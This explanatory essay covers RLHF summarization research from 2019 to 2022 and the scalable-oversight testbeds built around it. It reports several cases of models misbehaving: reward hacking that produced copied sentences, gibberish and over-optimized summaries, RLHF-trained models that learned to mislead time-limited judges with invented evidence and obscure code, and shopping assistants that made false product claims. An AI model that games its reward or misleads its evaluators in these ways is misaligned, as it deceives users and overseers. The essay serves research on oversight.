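Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their method would suit any task in which people can compare outputs, and named dialogue, machine translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music generation. They did not rank these against summarization. The table below compares the three other text tasks against the requirements for an oversight experiment.

| Task | Can people compare outputs? | Is there a good automatic score? | Can researchers raise the difficulty? | Does it split into parts? |
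|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Yes, after reading the source | No | Yes, with a longer source | Yes, by cutting up the source, with some loss of context |
| Dialogue | Yes for one reply, less easily for a whole conversation | No | Yes, with harder subjects or longer conversations | Poorly, because each reply depends on earlier ones |
| Translation | Yes, if they know both languages | Not a reliable one | Partly, for example with judges who know only one language | Yes, mostly passage by passage |
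| Question answering | Yes, if they can check the answers | Yes, where the answer is already known | Yes, with harder questions | Sometimes, but someone must work out how |

Translation is a weaker testbed in one respect, because length doesn't make most translations harder to judge the way it does summaries. Each page of a translated book corresponds to a page of the original, so a judge can check a few pages and form a fair opinion. She can't do this with a summary. To know whether a summary of a novel should mention a quarrel in chapter two, she has to know what comes of it in chapter thirty.

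Ziegler and colleagues noted that the goal of a dialogue is difficult to define without the person taking part in it. Two people may ask the same opening question but want different things, and a reply that looks worse at first may lead to a better conversation. In a dialogue experiment, researchers would have had to work out what the replies were meant to achieve as well as judge how good they were.

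Question answering was the strongest alternative. It includes both questions with known answers and questions that nobody can yet answer, and it is the natural setting for debate. But it is harder to split into smaller tasks than summarization. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a research report on ways to limit climate change. Someone might first ask for a list of the most promising measures, and then ask how effective reducing food waste would be. A person or a model has to think of each smaller question, and a poor choice can spoil the answer. Wu and colleagues noted that earlier experiments on question answering had split questions only one step deep, and that nobody yet knew how many natural tasks could be split up well.

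A simple program can divide a book into passages, so the model only has to learn to summarize what it receives. This let the team test learning from assisted judgments without first solving how to divide tasks, which the 2018 amplification experiments had also left to a hand-written program. However, researchers can learn little from success with summaries about tasks that are difficult to divide.

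### The missing answer key

Summarization also has a serious defect as a test, because experimenters can't check a summary's overall quality against a correct answer, as they can with a mathematics problem. If a new training method produces summaries that people like more, the summaries may be better, or the model may only have learned what makes people approve of a summary.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose judgments had trained it. A good result would show that the model had learned to satisfy those people, but not that they had judged what the researchers cared about. Training also rewards a model for exploiting any peculiarity in how people judge. In practice, the labelers turned out to favor summaries that copied whole sentences from the source.

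In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments," and trained the labelers to agree with those judgments. That standard is reasonable for a Reddit post, which a researcher can read carefully. But it works only while the researchers can judge the output better than the labelers can, so it can't be used for a task that is too hard for everyone.

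The objection is weaker for particular parts of quality. A careful reader can check whether the source supports what a summary claims. Researchers can also create errors on purpose, so that they know which version is right. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries and reversed who did what to whom, and their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. A test like this can't show whether a summary covers the most important points, which is much of what makes summaries hard to judge.

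The 2019 paper contains another test with a known answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained a program to tell positive product reviews from negative ones and used it as an artificial judge of cheerful writing. With 20,000 to 60,000 of its judgments, their method did nearly as well as training directly on the program's score. They also estimated the highest score any policy could reach without moving too far from the original language model. After the usual amount of training, their own policy still scored well below that.

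When the researchers used human judgments instead, labelers preferred the resulting model's cheerful passages to those of the program-trained model in 77% of cases. Some of that preference may reflect the labelers' own quirks, since the same group had supplied the training data. Even so, the result suggests that the program defined cheerful writing poorly, although it worked well for testing the learning process, and that a measure researchers can easily build may not measure what they want.

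The book project came closer to an independent check. During training, labelers saw only the model's input, which was either book text or lower-level summaries. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training, and paid two labelers to read each book and rate the summaries. The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. Someone who has read the whole book can catch an invented event or a missing ending that a labeler with only part of the text would miss, although their overall rating is still an opinion.

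Wu and colleagues also gave the summaries to a separate question-answering model and tested it with NarrativeQA, a set of questions and answers about books and films. If a summary contains the important facts, the model should be able to answer from it. This is at best a partial check on the summary. Results were substantially worse with smaller question-answering models, so a wrong answer could reflect a weakness in the model rather than the summary. The test also graded answers by word overlap with reference answers, using metrics including ROUGE and BLEU.

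### Tests where someone knows the answer

In his April 2019 slides, before the first summarization paper, Irving proposed testing debate in a domain "where we know the truth." Debaters would earn more for a successful lie than for successful honesty, and the reward for lying would keep rising until honesty lost. The point where honesty lost would show how much safety margin debate had. Summaries are poorly suited to this experiment because the experimenter needs to know for certain which debater is lying.

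In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a more general design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers would pick a task at which a model could outperform some people but not experts. The non-experts would train or supervise the model, with whatever help the researchers could devise, and the experts would then grade the result. She called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. With medical advice, for instance, people without medical training could supervise the model and doctors could check its work. If the doctors found the advice poor, the researchers would know that the supervision had failed, even if the supervisors were satisfied.

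The evaluation of book summaries later that year was set up in much the same way, except that the judges differed in reading time rather than expertise. The judges in the final evaluation had read the whole book, whereas those used during training had seen parts of it.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried the design on multiple-choice questions from two existing datasets. One covered academic and professional subjects that most participants did not know well, and the other asked about long passages that they had too little time to read. Participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong. With this help, they did better than the model alone and better than people without it. The researchers did not have to recruit experts to grade the answers, because the datasets already included the correct ones.

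That experiment can separate a correct answer from a persuasive one, which a comparison of summaries cannot. But it covers a narrower kind of work. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to pick the right answer, while a model writing a summary or a report also has to decide what to include. The design also depends on someone knowing the answer, so a supervision method that passes may still fail on questions no expert can answer. Researchers can therefore be more confident in rejecting a method that fails than in approving one that passes.

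Two oversight experiments from 2025 also used tasks where the experimenters could establish what was true, though neither used summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games, including one in which the overseer had to detect a backdoor hidden in code. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 with the help of AI debaters.

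## What went wrong when the method was first tried on language models in 2019?

Ziegler and colleagues applied the 2017 feedback loop, previously used on games and robots, to text. Their labelers preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's, and even preferred the trained models' summaries to summaries written by people. But the models' summaries consisted mostly of sentences copied from the source. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were better, and had to work out why their labelers disagreed.

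### Turning GPT-2 into a policy

The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it learned from web pages. It could already continue a story, and it would try to summarize a Reddit post if someone added "TL;DR:" to the end.

Labelers hired through Scale AI read an excerpt and picked the best of four outputs. Showing four outputs instead of two made better use of the time spent reading the excerpt. An earlier version of the task had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but labelers' standards drifted as the policy's output changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

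The researchers trained the reward model on these choices, using the 2017 preference formula extended to four options. They started from a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a single score, because scoring text required a grasp of English that the model could not have learned from a few thousand choices. They scaled the scores so that those for the original model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

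The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. The policy writes a batch of outputs and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes the choices behind better-than-expected outputs more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The researchers also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but this failed because each run used two million outputs, while even the largest experiments had only 60,000 human labels. The shared network needed many passes over those labels to maintain its scoring ability, and it then overfitted to them.

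### The KL penalty

A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what people have judged. To keep the policy close to such text, the researchers subtracted a cost from its reward:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here $R$ is the reward the policy receives for one output, such as a summary of a particular Reddit post, and $r$ is the reward model's score for that output. Given the same post, the policy produces the output with probability $\pi$ and the original language model with probability $\rho$. $\beta$ controls how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the original model. The logarithm's average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call this a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and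 colleagues.

Suppose a sensible summary scores 2, and training has raised its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is 6.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 and the policy receives a reward of 1.31. Suppose also that a string of nonsense exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 3. The original model would have written it once in $10^{30}$ attempts, and the policy now writes it once in a hundred. The ratio is $10^{28}$, its logarithm is 64.5, and the penalty is 6.45, so the policy receives −3.45. Training therefore favors the sensible summary, although the reward model gave the nonsense a higher score.

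The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.03, the same two outputs would score 1.79 and 1.07. The nonsense would still score lower, but a somewhat larger flaw in the reward model would make it score higher.

The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}} \propto \rho\, e^{r/\beta}$$

The best policy makes the original model's high-scoring outputs more common. If two summaries are equally likely under the original model and one scores 0.1 higher, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 28 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.03.

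The penalty also discourages the policy from writing the same thing every time, since an output it is certain to produce has a high $\pi$ and therefore a large penalty. In the style tasks, the penalty was part of the goal, because labelers judged only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at different distances from the original model, so for these tasks the researchers adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance. For cheerful text they chose an average logarithm of 10, so a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the original model.

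The researchers also trained a policy without the penalty, using the automatic judge of cheerfulness described earlier. When given the beginnings of a love scene, a quarrel about clothes, and a conversation about an exploded aircraft, the policy continued all of them with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The judge gave such passages a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding only a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish, because the bonus did not reward writing English.

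### Style needed few labels

With the penalty in place, 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuation to the original's for 86% of excerpts when judging description and 88% when judging cheerfulness. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did no better. GPT-2 had probably already learned what cheerful prose looks like, so people only had to indicate that they wanted it.

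In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police counter where a senior constable is studying some papers. Untuned GPT-2 continued with ordinary exchanges such as "Hello, can I help you?" In all three of the tuned model's continuations, the constable smiles. This is a narrow idea of happiness, but it fits the instructions, and the story still makes sense.

The figure of 5,000 understates the work, because Scale also gave its labelers test questions and discarded data from those who did badly. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that in a short training run this extra work could easily exceed the labeling itself, although the work of finding good labelers could serve several tasks.

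### Summaries made of copied sentences

The summarization tasks used 60,000 labels per dataset. Each pair of figures in the table below lists TL;DR (Reddit posts) first and CNN/Daily Mail (news articles) second. The supervised model was trained only to imitate the datasets' reference summaries.

| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied whole | Accurate, out of 30 | How often labelers preferred the tuned model |
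|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-2 | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | n/a |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised GPT-2 | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised GPT-2, then tuned | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| People (reference summaries) | 1% / 3% | Not counted | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | All | Not counted | 45% / 40% |

Labelers almost always preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written references. But they liked them less than a baseline that needs no training, which is to copy the first three sentences of the source.

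The tuned model copied selectively. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries and 78% of its news summaries with the source's first three words, but only 0.2% and 1.4% when the source began with an uninformative greeting or label. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers," but noted that untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the tuned model may have learned nothing from the reward model except to copy.

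A Reddit user began a long post about the singer Emma Blackery by explaining that it was originally meant as a YouTube comment. The user's own summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic." Tuned GPT-2 skipped the opening remark and copied the next few sentences, in which the user describes being a musician and finding Blackery's music moving. Supervised GPT-2 wrote that the user was jealous of her music and had no idea why. The post says that the user is jealous of Blackery's ability and has no idea why her music is so moving, but the model combined these into one claim.

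A labeler who picked the copied version here would have had good reason to. Reddit users' own summaries are sometimes jokes, and the supervised model often made mistakes when it paraphrased. According to Ziegler and colleagues, it swapped names and combined sentences in ways that made them false. The accuracy counts come from small samples that the researchers read themselves, but the gap on the Reddit posts, 26 out of 30 against 8, is too large to be explained by which posts they happened to read.

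### Why did the labelers prefer copies?

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down information that was not in the source, but not to mark down copying. Untuned GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and the result was usually accurate. Labelers followed the instructions and rewarded those outputs, and training made them more common.

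That explanation doesn't account for why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the human-written references, which OpenAI's researchers judged accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly and could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Looking for a matching sentence takes less time than deciding whether a paraphrase is faithful.

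The agreement figures give this second explanation some support. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same one of four summaries 46% of the time, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time. If labelers had merely been careless, they should have agreed with each other less often than with the more careful researchers. That was the pattern for cheerful writing, where the figures were 38% between labelers and 44% between a labeler and a researcher. On summaries, the labelers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. The margins of error are wide enough that this is only suggestive. (The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and labelers. The figures here follow its table, which assigns those two numbers to pairs of labelers.)

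Neither ROUGE nor the labelers' judgments reliably identified good summaries. Among the trained models, the one that learned first from the references and then from labelers scored highest on ROUGE, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries it wrote were accurate. The best way to satisfy the labelers was to copy the first three sentences of the text.

In the 2017 robot-hand accident, the person judging the robot could not see that the grasp was fake. The 2019 labelers, by contrast, had the whole source text in front of them and could have told a good summary from a copied one, but their instructions and working conditions gave them little reason to look for the difference.

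### Labels within half an hour

Those working conditions came partly from how the researchers trained the summarizers. The 2017 project had found that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns, so Ziegler and colleagues built a system that sent new outputs to labelers throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelers typically had to return their labels within about 30 minutes.

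Collecting labels continuously during training made quality control difficult. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices, and the researchers often discovered a decline in quality only after a run had finished. Engineering was also harder, because a bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training would break the whole run. The researchers often had to switch off continuous collection to find a fault, then switch it back on until another appeared.

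It is not clear how much the researchers gained by collecting labels throughout training. For the style tasks, labels collected at the start worked just as well. For summaries, labelers preferred the continuously trained model to one trained on 60,000 labels collected at the start for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The 64% is from the paper's table of results; its introduction gives 71%.) The researchers found that the second model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. But they warned that results varied considerably from run to run and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. On Reddit posts, labelers even preferred the model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%.

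Rushed labeling also weakened the comparison. The researchers initially thought continuous labeling would be crucial, so they collected labels under the same time pressure even for the experiments that didn't need it. Because both methods learned from these labels, the experiment could not show how a model would do with the same number of careful ones.

Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in large batches instead. They would train the reward model on one batch, freeze it while the policy trained, and then collect a new batch from the improved policy. People would still judge fresh outputs, but the researchers would have time to check the labels between rounds. Human labels were so expensive that the dataset would stay small, so retraining the reward model from scratch each time would take little compute.

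The researchers also questioned whether they should ask labelers to choose the best summary. Because people weigh faults differently, it is hard to tell a careless labeler from a careful one with different priorities. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Two labelers might disagree about which problem was worst but still accept that the other had found a real one. The researchers did not test this in 2019, though OpenAI's alignment team later trained models to write such criticisms.

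### A sign error

One night, the method worked perfectly towards the wrong goal. A change to the code had reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy meant to write cheerful text was trained to make it as unpleasant as possible. Reversing the whole reward would normally have produced gibberish, since the policy would also have earned more by moving away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the KL penalty a second time, which restored it. In effect, the reward became:

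$$R = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The reward model had learned this, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

The KL penalty kept the output fluent that night, but it did not separate good fluent text from bad, and it made this failure worse than gibberish would have been. Labelers were the people most likely to see what the policy was writing during the night, but they could not stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested an equivalent of the Andon cord, which any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

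### When the judge can't check

The copying model was at least mostly accurate, because its judges looked for sentences that matched the source, and a match is a fairly good sign of accuracy. Later researchers studied models whose judges relied on less reliable signs.

The best-known of these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, a model wrote programs and people had ten minutes to test each one.

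The models became more convincing without becoming noticeably more correct. People's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in another. In programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. People spent as long on the outputs as before, or slightly longer. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass people's own tests while being wrong.

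People had limited time when they evaluated the finished models, but the training rewards came from other sources. For the reading task, one reward came from judges who had no time limit, and another came from votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this because their participants usually wrote only two or three simple tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

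The reading result now looks weaker than it did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models had never seen the passages. A policy trained this way can only learn to sound right. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

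They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

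The team behind the 2024 paper replied that they had deliberately limited the judge's information because real evaluators often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentioned this. Chandna's group had retested only one of the paper's three settings and had not repeated the human evaluation. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and thought the strict limit on answer length might have encouraged dense code, but they doubted that this explained most of the programming result. The 2024 experiment is therefore good evidence of what a policy learns from a judge that cannot see the source, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where judges normally can see it.

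In some uses of AI, the judge lacks the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants that knew the details of each product, while the customer could see only its price. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had the feature 21% of the time before this training and 85% afterwards. When it knew the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 12% to 68%.

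Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the models' beliefs about the products. They concluded that the training had weakened the link between those beliefs and the models' claims more than it had distorted the beliefs themselves. The sales conversations were invented and another language model classified the claims, so the exact rates may not carry over to real products. But taking more care would not have helped these customers, because they had nothing to check the claims against, whereas the 2019 labelers had a source of at most 500 tokens, which takes a couple of minutes to read.

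## How did the 2020 summarization project get better results?

In 2019, labelers rewarded copied sentences, so the models learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues, including several researchers from the 2019 project, changed nearly every part of the method in 2020. As in 2019, labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones, but this time they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

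| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point | GPT-2, in some runs after training on reference summaries | A model trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries |
| Labels | Mostly collected during training, within about 30 minutes | Collected in large batches between rounds of training |
| Labelers | Hired and checked by Scale | About 80 contractors, trained and monitored by the researchers |
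| Policy and value networks | Shared | Separate |
| Training text for summaries | Reddit posts and news articles | Reddit posts only |

The researchers made most of these changes together, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. They did measure the effect of model size and tested the separate networks in isolation.

### Reddit posts instead of news

Stiennon and colleagues stopped training on CNN/Daily Mail because a program that copies the first three sentences of a news article is very hard to beat. Their labelers gave such copies an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summaries 5.54. The copies were 50% longer than the references, but the researchers estimated that copies of equal length would still score 5.68.

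This looked like the 2019 problem again, so the researchers read 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, a labeler had rated the copy at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for someone who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. The labelers had good reason to prefer copies to references like these. For example, one article was about a Dutch firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference described the robots' old car parts and the artist who built them, but mentioned neither the firm nor the event. The reference scored 3, and the article's first three sentences scored 7.

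Summaries that copied the opening of a Reddit post did badly in 2020, although the 2019 labelers had liked such summaries. The change of dataset therefore can't be the whole explanation. The new labelers had different instructions, and a 48-token limit left less room for copying. Training on feedback also no longer made the models copy much more. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback took 46% of its word pairs from the post, compared with 49% for the same model trained only by imitation. In the smaller model, feedback raised the share from 49% to 53%.

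The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose writers had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens. The narrow range made it easier to check later whether people preferred a model's summaries just because they were longer. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

### Training the labelers

OpenAI paid its contractors by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing. New labelers all judged the same set of summaries, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. After that, the researchers answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

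Labelers also had to read each summary and write down what they thought it meant before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. It also made it harder to use the 2019 shortcut of looking for matching sentences in the post, because labelers hadn't read the post yet.

On summaries from one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so labelers were probably no better than another researcher at predicting a researcher's choice. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73%.

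Many of the remaining disagreements came from hard choices. In one post, a bride whose mother had left when she was 14 worried that she would cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covered both the dress and her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second.

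Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison because it wanted more comparisons. Discarding uncertain labels, or all the labels from people who often disagreed with the researchers, did not improve the reward model.

### One post through the pipeline

The 20-year-old mentioned earlier was about to cycle to the beach for his first ever date, but his own summary made it sound as if he were dating again after a breakup. Suppose the researchers had used his post at every stage.

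They first train a model to imitate Reddit users' summaries. If his post is in the training set, training makes the model more likely to produce his misleading summary. Imitation can't treat the misleading phrase as a worse mistake than a clumsy synonym. For his post, the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way produced a summary in which he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days earlier and asks what to bring and do. The summary is accurate but omits that he has never been on a date.

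A labeler then compares two summaries, perhaps the man's own and the model's. She reads his first and writes that it is about someone who has just left a long relationship. When she reads the post, she sees that she was wrong. She then marks on a nine-point scale how confident she is that the model's summary is better.

The reward model starts as a copy of the imitation model. It learns from her choice to give the model's summary a higher score than the man's. The researchers then shift all the scores so that reference summaries average 0.

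Finally, the researchers train another copy of the imitation model as the policy, using PPO as in 2019, and the KL penalty keeps it close to the imitation model. After a million summaries, the larger policy wrote the accurate summary described earlier, which mentions that this is his first ever date.

The reward model scores only finished summaries, so PPO uses a value network to evaluate individual tokens. This network predicts the final reward from the tokens written so far. If a summary scores higher than the network predicted partway through, PPO reinforces the tokens that followed. In 2019 the value network shared its parameters with the policy, and training one could damage the other. In 2020, separate networks earned clearly higher rewards but needed more memory.

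The researchers followed the plan from 2019, alternating between collecting new batches of labels and training against a fixed reward model. They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on nearly all of the 64,832 they eventually released. The new batches and the KL penalty probably both helped prevent the bizarre behavior seen in 2017 when all the comparisons came from the start of training.

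### How good were the summaries?

The researchers asked labelers to compare each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

Some of this advantage came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and how the two lengths compared, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. The larger model's 70% fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

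Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger feedback model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the reference summaries. Feedback improved coverage of the important points most, though it also improved accuracy and clarity.

These judges came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels, so they could be expected to favor the feedback models somewhat. But labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time in the main evaluation, which limits how much this could have mattered. It suggests that the models were not just exploiting a standard that only the labelers held, as the 2019 models had.

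The researchers then had their models summarize news articles without any further training.

| Source of news summaries | Learned from summaries of | Average length in characters | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | n/a | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters | News | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries | n/a | 314 | 5.54 |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion | News | 300 | 5.40 |
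| Feedback model, 6.7 billion | Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion | Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size that had trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. OpenAI also said in its post that the feedback model's summaries rated higher than the references at equal length. That claim is less certain because almost all of the model's summaries were much shorter than the references, so the length correction had to estimate how it would do at lengths it rarely wrote.

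### When a higher score meant a worse summary

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a policy against the reward model before people stopped liking the summaries. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.10, the policy ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 from the imitation model. At 0.07 it reached 9.4, and at 0.05 it reached 19. At a divergence of 19, a typical summary from the policy was about 180 million times as probable under the policy as under the imitation model. The most extreme policy reached a divergence of about 250, which makes that ratio a 109-digit number.

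Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. As the reward model's scores rose, labelers at first liked the summaries more, but then their preference fell while the scores kept rising. This over-optimization eventually made the scores anti-correlated with labelers' preferences. The best policies had roughly the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the references. Beyond that level, the reward model had few good examples to learn from.

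In one post, a 28-year-old man in San Jose asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics. The over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with an abusive demand to change a "policy." A summary of another post, about a work computer, contained the same misspelled "postponees" and nearly the same ending. Both summaries still conveyed roughly what the posts were about.

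The researchers could see some flaws in the reward models without optimizing a policy against them. They had people improve existing summaries and checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edits made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, the same rate at which human judges preferred it. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time (63% in the paper's main text), while people preferred it 76% of the time. The scores therefore rewarded a policy for writing more than people wanted.

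Another test used posts in which people described embarrassing incidents without asking for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summary, which made it worse. The smaller reward model scored the worse version higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts asked for help with relationships, so the smaller model had probably learned to treat such a question as a sign of a good summary. The strange demands at the end of the over-optimized summaries look like an exaggerated version of the same mistake.

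### A formula for the rise and fall

Mapping this curve precisely would have required a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project on following instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They could then check the gold score at any point while optimizing policies against the smaller models.

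They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$, which means drawing $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ needs no further training, and its KL divergence has a simple formula:

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 64 summaries therefore gives a divergence of only 3.2. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows one of two curves:

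$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b \log d)$$

$a$ measures how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and $b$ measures how quickly errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method of optimization. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$. The gold score rises until $d$ reaches 2.5, at a KL divergence of 6.25, where the gain is 1.25. It then falls, and the gain is back to zero when $d$ reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

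Larger reward models and more data allowed higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization, apparently because they started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies.

Over-optimization lowered real quality in the experiments, so the reward models' errors must have been more harmful than ordinary random noise. Suppose the reward model's score were the true quality plus random noise. Picking high scores would then partly select for lucky noise, so the real gain would be smaller than the predicted one. If quality and noise were independent and varied equally, each extra point of score would bring half a point of real quality, and quality would never fall.

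Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance from the starting model, and a heavier penalty just made them stop closer to it. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't help a policy find better outputs within a given distance.

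The gold model was the same type of neural network as the models imitating it, so people's judgments might produce a different curve. But the 2020 experiment with human labelers showed the same rise and fall, which makes the general result more convincing than the exact formulas.

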